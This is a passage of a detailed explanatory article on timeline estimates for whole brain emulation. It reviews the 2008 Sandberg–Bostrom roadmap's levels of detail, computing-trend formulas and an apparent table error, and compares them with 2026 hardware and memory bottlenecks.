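# Timeline estimates for whole brain emulation in the late 2000s

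## What brain emulation is and how the 2008 roadmap approached its timing

Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer so that it behaves essentially as the original brain did. Nobody has yet done this for any mammal. Novelists have written about the idea since at least the 1950s. According to *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle attempted a first careful technical analysis in 1989, and the neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the present name in 2000.

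The usual reference point for the timing of brain emulation is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a long technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied humanity's prospects. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a given sum of money could first buy a computer able to hold and run a model of a human brain. How useful such a date is depends on what the computer is meant to run.

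### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom explain the word "emulation" through the computer emulator, a program that lets one machine run software written for another. It reproduces the other machine's processor, memory, input and output by copying what the electronics do to stored information, not the electronics themselves. *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020), from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that Koene founded, gives the example of a Nintendo emulator on a PC. Its bitwise operations have to match the console's, but the quality of the original silicon doesn't matter. A brain emulation would likewise copy the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description, whereas a simulation copies only the outward results.

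*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and gives a language model trained on somebody's diary as an example of mere simulation. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none. A diary contains far too little information to determine what its writer's brain is like.

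Simulation and emulation also have strict definitions. The first system has a state *x* that changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) for an input *I*, and its output is *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with state *X* and rule *F*, simulates the first if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

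Nothing can simulate a chaotic system in this strict sense, because any small difference at the start grows until the outputs diverge. Even a network of three neurons (nerve cells) can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a weaker standard, in which an emulation may diverge from the original as long as it stays within what the original might have done under the same noise. That seems reasonable, since real brains work despite a good deal of noise, but it makes success harder to check because nobody can compare two records and look for a match.

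Building an emulation in this sense requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes state, but not a theory of how the parts together produce thought. Sandberg and Bostrom note that researchers still need some theory to decide which data matter, and some knowledge of higher functions to judge whether the model is working.

### The Oxford workshop

The institute held the workshop behind the roadmap in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The economist Robin Hanson, who attended, wrote in his post *Scientists as Parrots* (2007) that about a dozen people came, most of them scientists who scan or model brains. The participants included John Fiala and Kenneth Hayworth, who worked on imaging brain tissue, along with Koene, Merkle, the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas and the philosopher Toby Ord. The organisers left out the social and economic consequences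 of emulation, the philosophy of mind, personal identity and ethics. A commenter signing as Nick, evidently Bostrom, replied to Hanson's post that the aim was a better basis for projecting how long emulation might take, if it ever becomes possible.

The two-day meeting produced no joint forecast. Hanson found the scientists excited about the prospects but worried that a consensus statement on feasibility and rates of progress would hurt their funding. They described their research to funding agencies in other terms, and they expected the agencies to react badly to the words "whole brain emulation". The roadmap is therefore Sandberg and Bostrom's own synthesis of a white paper circulated among the participants and additions the participants suggested before, during and after the meeting. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft. In May 2023, Sandberg co-chaired the follow-up meeting in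 Oxford that produced Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023).

Koene was blunter, telling Muehlhauser that those involved pretty much agreed the 2008 report was not a roadmap, since it gave no detailed plan for reaching emulation. In his view, it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and neglected how to work out what an unknown piece of tissue does to the signals passing through it. This criticism is partly fair. Sandberg and Bostrom do say that estimating working properties from images is the hardest and least understood step in interpreting a scan, and they sketch experiments to find out whether it can be done, but the dates they calculate do not depend on the answer.

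### Three capabilities and a ladder of animals

Brain emulation requires three capabilities. Scanning means preserving a brain, slicing it and imaging all of it finely enough to show the structures that matter. Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), identifies cell types and estimates the parameters that describe how each part behaves. Simulation means running the model, which requires memory, processing power, fast links between processors, and at least a crude body and environment for the model to interact with.

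The technologies needed for emulation advance for different reasons, which affects how well they can be forecast. Mass-market demand drives computing, regardless of progress in neuroscience, while research budgets drive microscopy and the modelling of neurons. A few capabilities, such as imaging very large volumes of tissue and inferring function from the images, have almost no use outside emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom call these the hardest to forecast. Computing was the one with a long, fairly smooth record to extrapolate, which helps explain why the earliest-year tables are about computers.

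The 2008 roadmap divides the route to human brain emulation into two phases. In the first, researchers develop the methods on small samples and determine how much detail an emulation needs. The second begins once an automated pipeline can turn a piece of tissue into a model with little human help. After that, the work is mostly scaling up. The milestones run from partial systems such as a retina to the worm *C. elegans*, with its fixed set of 302 neurons, then to an invertebrate that can learn, such as a snail or an insect, then to a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human. At the snail or insect stage, researchers could train the animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation still gives the trained response.

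Sandberg and Bostrom rank success in brain emulation on a scale. It starts with a parts list, a complete scan and a database combining the two, none of which is an emulation. A functional emulation would show basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep. A species-generic human emulation would have the full human range of behaviour and capacity to learn, but need not emulate anyone in particular. An individual emulation would resemble one person's brain more than any other and keep most of that person's memories and skills. Above these levels, they list filling a person's social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original, but mostly leave these unexamined.

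An emulation of a particular person's brain could be much less accurate than one of a generic human brain. Patterns common across brains might help software interpret a scan, but departures from those patterns may be what make a person's brain individual.

### How much detail

At the workshop, Fiala introduced a ranking of models by detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted into eleven levels. Each level from 4 to 10 includes the content of the previous level and adds to it.

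| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing state of synapses |
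| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Position and random behaviour of each molecule |
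| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Levels further down the table require much more computing power but less insight into how the brain works. Physicists understand the basic mechanics of molecules well, but nobody can say in comparable terms what a brain region computes.

At level 4, each neuron is a simple unit. In the simplest version, the integrate-and-fire model, the neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses and sends out a pulse, or spike, when the sum passes a threshold. The model includes which neurons connect, how strong each synapse is and when each neuron fires, but leaves out the neuron's shape and most of its internal processes.

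Level 5 includes the neuron's shape. Modellers divide the neuron's branches into compartments, segments short enough for the voltage to be nearly uniform within each, and treat every compartment as a small electrical circuit. The cell membrane stores charge, and the ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) act as variable resistors. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the classic equations for such a circuit in 1952. Solving them takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations per millisecond of activity, compared with about 5 for integrate-and-fire, and a detailed neuron may need some ten thousand compartments. The added detail captures events that level 4 misses, because parts of a single neuron's branches can act as small networks.

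For each compartment, Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules that cells make and use. These matter because some chemical signals can shift a whole network from one pattern of firing to another.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most attendees favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that an emulation might need elements of level 8 or 9, at least initially, though most of a mature one could run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, while other participants put that minimum at level 5. Fiala also thought that fully accounting for the contributions of ion channels and internal chemistry would probably take level 6 or deeper.

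This evidence is thin, since it comes from an informal poll of about a dozen people, many of whom already built such models. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on levels 4 to 6 because of it. The choice of level matters a great deal, as by their figures going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the processing requirement by ten thousand. Later work has not settled which level is needed. Koene suspected in 2014 that an emulation would gather most of its data at one level and go deeper in places. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the necessary detail as unresolved, and they list hormones and glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, among the things that might matter.

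### Scale separation and the other assumptions

Choosing a level of detail for an emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that events below some size affect larger-scale behavior only in ways that a summary can capture. A model can then include the summary and omit the events.

A laser meets this condition. Its cavity contains roughly 10²³ atoms, all interacting with the light, and no computer could follow each of them. But when the laser switches on, the light field changes far more slowly than the atoms do. The atoms settle almost at once into whatever state the light imposes, so physicists can replace them with their response to the light and solve equations for the light alone. Turbulent water has no such gap. Large eddies break into smaller and smaller ones, and eddies of many sizes and speeds are active together, so there is no clear scale below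 which the details can be summarised.

A model of the brain can be complete at some level between atoms and whole regions if the brain resembles the laser. If it is more like the turbulent water, a model at any level will omit lower-level influences that help determine what happens next. Such a model might still reproduce particular recordings, but its internal dynamics would differ from the brain's, so it would be a simulation rather than an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that demonstrating that the brain works this way would show whole brain emulation to be infeasible.

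The 2008 roadmap suggests that the cut might fall at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace detailed chemistry, or between single molecules and concentrations. The evidence is mixed. Stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's sensory decision, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. Chemical processes inside neurons also run on timescales from under a millisecond to weeks, which looks more like turbulence, with its crowded range of scales, than like a laser. But Koene points out that bursts of spikes and redundant groups of neurons make the brain more predictable, so much of the fine detail plausibly has little effect. Researchers could settle the question piece by piece by emulating a small neural system at several resolutions and finding where extra detail stops changing the behaviour that matters.

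The remaining assumptions need less explanation:

- Any uncomputable part of brain activity makes no difference to behaviour.
- Scientists can understand the components at the chosen level well enough to model them, without understanding the brain as a whole.
- Somebody can build a computer large enough to run the model.
- The brain and some parts of the body are enough to produce accurate behaviour.

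Koene agreed with most of these but thought it odd to list the last one, because how much of the body to include is a choice rather than an obstacle. None of them requires a theory of consciousness. Only the claim that an emulation would have experiences also assumes that the same mental state can arise in different physical materials.

### From a requirement to a year

Once the level is fixed, the timing estimate is arithmetic. Count the entities that the model has to update, multiply by the operations each update takes and by the number of updates per second, and the product is the required speed in FLOPS (arithmetic operations on decimal-type numbers per second). For memory, multiply the entities by the bytes that each one needs. Then extend the trend in what money buys. If computers improve tenfold every *D* years, a span that Sandberg and Bostrom call the decade time, then

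earliest year = present year + *D* × log₁₀(speed needed ÷ speed the budget buys now).

If *D* is five years, a model that needs a thousand times more computing capacity than the budget buys today becomes affordable in fifteen years. Sandberg and Bostrom set the budget at $1 million, and their estimates for processing power at levels 4 to 6 ranged from 2019 to 2087, depending on the level and the trend. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, underestimating the requirement tenfold moves the date by only about five years. Choosing the wrong level, or a change in the trend, can cause a much larger error.

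Each of these years is an estimate of when someone with the money could buy the necessary computer, though a larger budget or more efficient software could bring the date forward somewhat. Emulation also requires a scanned brain and the knowledge to turn the images into working neurons, so it has to wait for whichever capability comes last. Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that this would be computing power or the funding for large scanning facilities. If computing came last, they argued, increasingly complex animal emulations would appear along the way and society would have time to adapt. If scanning resolution, interpretation or the modelling of neurons came last, sufficient computing power would already be available, and the move from simple animals to humans could be sudden.

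They attached no probabilities to these orderings. The closest they came to giving an arrival date was to say that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, an estimate based on computer requirements alone. The first explicit model of when everything needed might be available was Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014).

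## Dates from computing trends

The trends behind the roadmap's earliest-year tables can now be checked against real machines built since 2008. The tables also contain an error that makes some of the most quoted dates about seven years too early for the budget in the column heading.

### The computing load

At level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, so the connections account for nearly all the computation. Updating them a thousand times a second takes 10¹⁸ FLOPS. At level 5, each neuron has ten thousand compartments, for 10¹⁵ in all. Each compartment takes about a thousand operations per step, at ten thousand steps a second, for a total of 10²² FLOPS. At level 6, they assume ten times as many compartments and a hundred chemicals tracked in each, which brings the total to 10²⁵ FLOPS.

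They calculate memory separately. A level 4 connection takes eight bytes, four for its destination and four for its current state, so 10¹⁵ connections take 8,000 terabytes. At level 5, each compartment has ten state variables of one byte each, for a total of 10,000 terabytes. Moving from level 4 to level 5 requires ten thousand times as much computation but only 25% more memory.

| Level | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Year, commodity trend | Year, supercomputer trend | Memory needed (terabytes) | Year, memory trend |
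| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6, metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 1,000,000 | 2029 |

All the years are for a budget of $1 million, according to the column headings. From these figures, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that storing a brain model in working memory looked feasible in the foreseeable future and that running it in real time was the more serious problem.

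The speeds are order-of-magnitude figures, and some don't match the inputs given for them. The level 4 row lists ten operations per connection, which would make the total 10¹⁹ instead of 10¹⁸. The level 5 row gives a thousand operations per millisecond but applies them to every tenth of a millisecond, so the total should arguably be 10²¹. An appendix gives only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS for the same kind of compartment model, because it treats 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second. The first two discrepancies hardly matter, since a factor of ten moves a date by four to six years. But the corrected appendix figure is a thousand times higher, at 1.2 × 10²¹, and anyone who relied on the original would think a detailed compartment model needs about as much computing power as a simple spiking one.

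Earlier estimates of the brain's processing power varied far more than this. Those Sandberg and Bostrom collected run from 10¹² operations per second, the low end of a range Ralph Merkle got by scaling up from the retina, to 10²⁸ FLOPS, for a proposal that the protein tubes inside neurons compute on nanosecond timescales. Some were estimates of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities, which could be much less than the amount needed to copy its mechanisms. This is one reason to start from a level of emulation, as the table does, rather than from a single figure for the brain.

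### Two growth rates

The commodity trend comes from a long record of off-the-shelf computers and their prices, compiled by John McCallum. After adjusting prices to 2007 dollars, Sandberg and Bostrom found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. The economist William Nordhaus had assembled a separate dataset reaching back to the 1800s, and its electronic era shows the same 5.6 years. Brain models need arithmetic on decimal-type numbers, which had improved slightly more slowly than instruction speed in general, so the formula includes a correction of 0.88:

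MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (*t* − 2007) / 5.6)

Here *t* is the year, and an MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. The corrected decade time is 5.6 ÷ 0.88, or about 6.4 years.

At level 5, for example, getting 10²² FLOPS for $1 million means getting 10¹⁶ FLOPS, or 10¹⁰ MFLOPS, per dollar, which is 4.3 billion times the 2.33 MFLOPS that a dollar bought in 2007. The base-10 logarithm of 4.3 billion is 9.63, and 9.63 decade times of 6.36 years each make 61.3 years. Counting from 2007 gives 2068, which matches the printed date.

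The result is sensitive to the growth rate. Fits to different twenty-year stretches of the record gave times for a tenfold increase that clustered around 3.5, 4.4 and 8.7 years, and Sandberg and Bostrom treated 3.5 to 8.7 years as the plausible range. The table shows only the middle case, but level 5 would become affordable in 2045 at 3.5 years and in 2102 at 8.7 years.

For supercomputers they used the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest machines that comes out twice a year. Its ranking depends on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large, dense system of linear equations in 64-bit numbers (about sixteen significant digits, also called double precision). Between 1993 and 2008 the speeds on the list grew tenfold every 3.7 years. The list includes no prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom took their starting point from a single machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which in 2008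 delivered 1.026 petaflops (a petaflops is 10¹⁵ FLOPS) for about $100 million:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((*t* − 2008) / 3.7)

This formula has a serious weakness because it uses the 3.7 years, which describe how fast supercomputers gained speed, where it should use how fast they gained speed per dollar. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves suggest that supercomputers improved faster than single processors because the number of processors in each machine was also growing exponentially. More processors usually cost more money, so to the extent that owners were spending more, the formula overstates how fast computing became cheaper.

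Roadrunner was also an unreliable starting point. It cost about $97 per gigaflops (a billion FLOPS), while a small home-built cluster called Microwulf had cost $48 per gigaflops in 2007 and a Sun mainframe cost more than $496. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge this spread and attach an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten to the formula, but their table does not reflect it.

### The column headed "$1 million"

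The printed supercomputer years do not follow from the supercomputer formula at $1 million. At level 4, $1 million has to buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 10⁶ MFLOPS per dollar. Dividing by 10.26 gives about 97,500, and multiplying the logarithm of that, 4.99, by 3.7 gives 18.5 years. The date should therefore be 2026, but the table has 2019.

The gap is about 7.4 years in every row, which is exactly two decade times, or a factor of a hundred in price. The column therefore evidently shows what a machine costing $100 million, the price of Roadrunner, could do. The level 3 row gives 2008 as the earliest year for 10¹⁵ FLOPS, which $1 million could not have bought that year, and a footnote cites Roadrunner's performance in May 2008.

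The following table recalculates the years from the 2008 formula, dropping fractions of a year.

| Level | Printed under "$1 million" | Formula at $1 million | Formula at $100 million | Formula at $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2019 | 2026 | 2019 | 2015 |
| 5 | 2033 | 2041 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 6 | 2044 | 2052 | 2044 | 2041 |

The same error affects the advice for a crash programme. For a "Manhattan project" spending $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom advise subtracting 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. That is three decade times, which would be right for an increase from $1 million to $1 billion, but the supercomputer dates already assume $100 million. The correct deduction is therefore only one decade time, or 3.7 years. Subtracting 11.1 years puts a level 4 computer in 2008, when $1 billion would have bought about ten Roadrunners, with one hundredth of the required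 speed. The corresponding deduction for commodity computers, 19.1 years, is correct because those dates do assume $1 million.

Smaller brains need less computing, so they could be emulated earlier, and the error does not affect the length of these gaps. If computing scales with the number of synapses, a macaque emulation needs 14% of the computing a human one does, and a mouse emulation 0.1%. On the commodity trend, a macaque emulation would be affordable 5.4 years before a human one, and a mouse emulation 19 years before. On the supercomputer trend, the leads are 3.2 and 11 years. The slower hardware improves, the longer the interval between the first animal emulations and the first human one.

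The corrected dates still support the conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, but with a smaller margin. The supercomputer formula gives 2041 for a budget of $1 million. The commodity formula gives 2068 for the same budget, and 2049 only if the budget rises to $1 billion.

A 2011 draft article on the intelligence explosion (the idea that machines able to improve their own designs could rapidly become far more capable) mistakenly used the memory table to date when there would be enough computing capacity for a spiking network (2019) and for a model that includes metabolites (2029). The mistake was easy to miss because 2019 appears for level 4 in both tables. A commenter pointed out that processing power was the tighter constraint and gave the matching dates as 2033 for electrophysiology and 2044 for the metabolome. The commenter used the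 right table but took the dates from the mislabelled column, so at $1 million they should have been 2041 and 2052.

### The trends against the machines of 2026

For 2026, the commodity formula predicts that $1 million buys about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, and the supercomputer formula predicts 7.5 × 10¹⁷. The predictions differ by a factor of more than three hundred, so even rough price data is enough to distinguish between them.

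The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, an article from a trade publication on large computers, estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs around $40,000 and performs at most 45 trillion 64-bit operations per second. For AMD's MI300X, it gives about $22,500 and 81.7 trillion. A million dollars therefore buys 25 of the Nvidia chips, with a combined peak of 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, or 44 of the AMD chips, with 3.6 × 10¹⁵. These figures are for the chips alone and exclude the servers, cabling and cooling needed to build a computer from them, and neither chip is the newest on sale. The formula's million is in 2007 dollars, though, which would be roughly $1.6 million today and buy more chips.

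Even with those allowances, the commodity formula is remarkably accurate. The only one of its printed dates that has passed, 2023 for the 10¹⁵ FLOPS of level 3, was also about right. The supercomputer formula is too optimistic by a factor of between 200 and 700.

The TOP500 list provides a check that does not require guessing prices. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that the Chinese machine LineShine took first place in June with 2.198 exaflops (1 exaflops is 10¹⁸ FLOPS). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the same speed for November. The slowest machine on the November list reached 2.857 petaflops, according to 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026).

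| What the 2008 trend describes (64-bit) | Predicted | Actual | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million of commodity computing, 2026 | 2.3 petaflops | 1.1 to 3.6 petaflops | None to speak of |
| $1 million of supercomputing, 2026 | 750 petaflops | 1.1 to 3.6 petaflops | 200 to 700 times |
| Fastest machine, June 2026, growing from Roadrunner | 75 exaflops | 2.2 exaflops | 34 times |
| 500th machine, November 2026 | About 600 petaflops | 2.857 petaflops | About 200 times |

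The last row uses a third formula, for the slowest machine on the list, which Sandberg and Bostrom priced at around $10 million. They give its 2008 speed as 8.996 × 10⁶ FLOPS, but the unit must be MFLOPS, which makes it about nine teraflops (9 × 10¹² FLOPS). If speed grows tenfold every 3.92 years, the 500th machine would reach the level 4 requirement of one exaflops at the end of 2027. In November 2026 only five machines in the world had reached it. The trend implies 75 exaflops for a single leading machine, almost four times the 19.57 exaflops that 翁 gives for all 500 machines combined now.

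The slowdown was already visible by 2017. AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017) found that a top machine delivered a gigaflops on Linpack for around $3, while the 2008 formula implied about 36 cents. Going from Roadrunner's $97 to $3 in nine years is a tenfold drop about every six years, much closer to the commodity rate than to the formula's 3.7 years.

The price of computing power fell unevenly across successive machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Next Platform estimates, adjusting for inflation and using peak 64-bit speed, that a petaflops cost $82 million on Jaguar, $6.5 million on Titan, a little over $1 million on Summit and $400,000 on Frontier. Titan followed Jaguar by about three years and cut the price nearly thirteenfold, helped by a switch to graphics processors. Frontier came about four years after Summit and cut the price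 by a factor of two and a half. From Jaguar to Frontier, the average time for a tenfold drop in price was a little more than five years.

The price of a single machine can mislead badly, which is another reason to distrust a formula built on Roadrunner alone. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* describes Aurora, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory that looks extraordinarily cheap for its speed. Intel had delivered it years late and written off $300 million of the $500 million contract. Sources also differ on Frontier's price. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives a reported hardware cost of $200 million, while the $400,000 per petaflops above implies several times as much for the whole machine.

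Going by the $200 million figure, the level 4 milestone arrived in 2022, three years after the printed date and at twice Roadrunner's price. That is a reasonable result for a forecast made in 2008, but the gap widens over time. If Roadrunner is kept as the starting point but the decade time is 5.5 years, in line with progress since 2008, $1 million would buy the level 4 requirement in about 2035, level 5 in 2057 and level 6 in 2073.

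Budgets have grown much faster than the roadmap assumed. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year from 2019, and that xAI's Colossus contained over $7 billion of hardware by June 2025. That is seven times the cost of the hypothetical Manhattan project, though xAI built Colossus to train AI, not to run brain models. The same spending helps to explain why the TOP500 looks stagnant. Only 27 systems were new in November, the fewest in the list's history, and the organisers reportedly attribute this to new hardware going into AI clusters. The world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, each of which performs 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Together they could do about 10²¹ such operations per second, a tenth of the printed requirement for level 5.

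### Precision, power and memory prices

These comparisons use 64-bit arithmetic because Linpack does. A brain model could probably use shorter numbers for most of its state, and chips process those faster. According to TOP500, the American supercomputer El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on a mixed-precision version of Linpack, compared with 1.8 in 64-bit. Very little of that gain would carry over to a brain model, because it comes largely from circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. A brain's connections are sparse, since each neuron links to a few thousand others out of 86 billion.

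Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate in 2008 over whether consumer graphics cards already cost about $0.2 per gigaflops. At that price, $1 million of graphics cards would have bought 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, more than the 64-bit peak of either chip priced above. But the graphics figure refers to 32-bit arithmetic, so the two are not directly comparable. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such hardware might improve the outlook by several orders of magnitude if brain models could run on it, but they left it out of the table.

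The tables do not account for limits on electricity, although an appendix discusses them. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study in which DeBenedictis expected heat to become the main obstacle for massively parallel machines, though not for another ten to twenty years. The most efficient system on the June 2026 list performs 73 billion 64-bit operations per second for each watt. At that rate, a level 4 model would draw about 14 megawatts, less than several existing supercomputers. A level 5 model at 10²² FLOPS would draw 136 gigawatts, roughly the output of 130 large nuclear reactors. The detailed levels would therefore need a very large gain in efficiency as well as cheaper chips.

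Memory has fallen far behind its trend. In Sandberg and Bostrom's projection, memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years and $1 million buys 8,000 terabytes in 2019, which implies a price of about 12 cents a gigabyte. Ordinary computer memory still costs dollars per gigabyte, and the fast memory attached to AI chips costs even more. A B200 holds 180 gigabytes, so the 25 chips that $1 million buys hold 4.5 terabytes. That is about one 1,800th of the level 4 memory requirement, while the same chips supply about one 900th of the required arithmetic. In the 2008 tables, memory became affordable before processing power at every level, by many years on the commodity trend.

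### Newer estimates of the requirement

The estimated computing requirement has changed too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a real-time model of a human brain needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. Their reference case has 86 billion neurons of five compartments each and 170 trillion synapses, all updated ten thousand times a second. It includes the brief strengthening and weakening of synapses during activity but leaves out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes that underlie learning. With this requirement, the 2008 commodity formula gives a date of 2050 for a $1 million computer that could run the model.

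The newer estimate is about seven hundred times lower than the level 5 figure in the roadmap, mainly because it uses five compartments per neuron instead of ten thousand. Whether five are enough is an open scientific question that can't be settled from hardware trends. Scaling the newer estimate back up to ten thousand compartments gives about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPS, within a factor of about two of the 1.2 × 10²¹ that the appendix should have printed. The two reports therefore give fairly similar figures for the computation needed per compartment.

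Synapses account for 98% of the newer total, but most of that computation is unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire perhaps one to five times a second, so if a program updates each synapse ten thousand times a second, almost every update happens when no signal has arrived. Between signals, the synapse's variables decay along a known curve. An event-driven program can therefore wait until a spike arrives and then calculate the decay in one step. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 operations per second for constant updating. If neurons fire once a second on average, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The neurons still need continuous updating, which takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS and now makes up most of the total.

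Long-term plasticity and the overheads of a real program would add to this, but a total between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOPS seems reasonable. A model with some internal electrical detail could then run on about as many FLOPS as were estimated in the roadmap for simple spiking neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom had allowed for this possibility. They conservatively assumed no improvement in algorithms, but noted that raw computing power could cease to be a limit if models' demands grew more slowly than their size.

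### Why memory and communication now limit more than arithmetic

Event-driven updating does not reduce the amount of data stored, because the computer must keep the strength and destination of every synapse, even a silent one, in fast memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and storing the extra variables for long-term plasticity roughly doubles that. The memory requirement is thus within a factor of three of the 8,000 terabytes estimated in 2008, while the arithmetic needed for a model with compartments has dropped by a factor of ten thousand or more.

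The chip counts below illustrate the effect for the five-compartment model without long-term plasticity, using 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move about three terabytes a second between that memory and its processors.

| Resource | H100s needed, updating every synapse at every step | H100s needed, updating a synapse when a spike arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 4,800 |
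| Space to hold the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Traffic between memory and processor | 9 million | 3,600 at full rated speed, 12,000 to 36,000 in practice |

With constant updating, the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Event-driven updating reduces the traffic to a manageable level, but spikes call up synapses scattered across memory, and chips handle such requests at only a fraction of their rated speed. The machine must still be large just to hold the model. Renting 34,000 H100s at about $2 per chip per hour would cost about $68,000 an hour, so $1 million would pay for less than fifteen hours. Storing numbers in fewer bits would reduce the chip count somewhat. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce it much more, but nobody has shown that a biologically detailed model still behaves properly afterwards.

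Zanichelli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for mammalian brains in general, naming memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated this. Their data showed memory capacity per dollar growing tenfold in 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve by as much, and they warned that an emulation might need many small processors, each with its own memory. They also quoted a 2007 estimate by John Fiala that measured the brain's requirement as data traffic, at 256,000 terabytes a second. But they doubted that storage would be the main constraint because they expected an emulation to update most of its variables at every step, an assumption that event-driven methods weaken.

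Supercomputer rankings show the same imbalance outside neuroscience. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark solves sparse equations, which require fetching a lot of data and doing little computation on each item. According to TOP500, LineShine holds the record at 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack speed. Fugaku, in service since 2020, reaches 16 petaflops with a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed. Sparse performance at the top has risen by less than 40% while the Linpack record grew fivefold. A brain model, though not the same computation, is far more like the sparse benchmark than like Linpack, the dense benchmark on which the 2008 supercomputer trend rests.

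Communication between chips also limits how fast an emulation could run. Each neuron has about 2,000 synapses, and many of them will be on other chips, so a single spike may have to travel to many chips. At ten thousand steps per second, all the chips have 100 microseconds to finish their calculations, exchange spikes and synchronize before the next step. Running the model a hundred times faster than real time would leave one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between two chips and back. Adding more chips would not help, because it would reduce each chip's calculations but not the time spent waiting for messages.

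## Estimates of the time and cost of scanning a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated how long it would take to scan a human brain. They assumed that technicians would slice up the brain after death, because this is technologically the simplest approach.

### Why synapses set the resolution

The main product of a scan is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. To make one, software must trace every axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, from the cell body to its last synapse. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nm.

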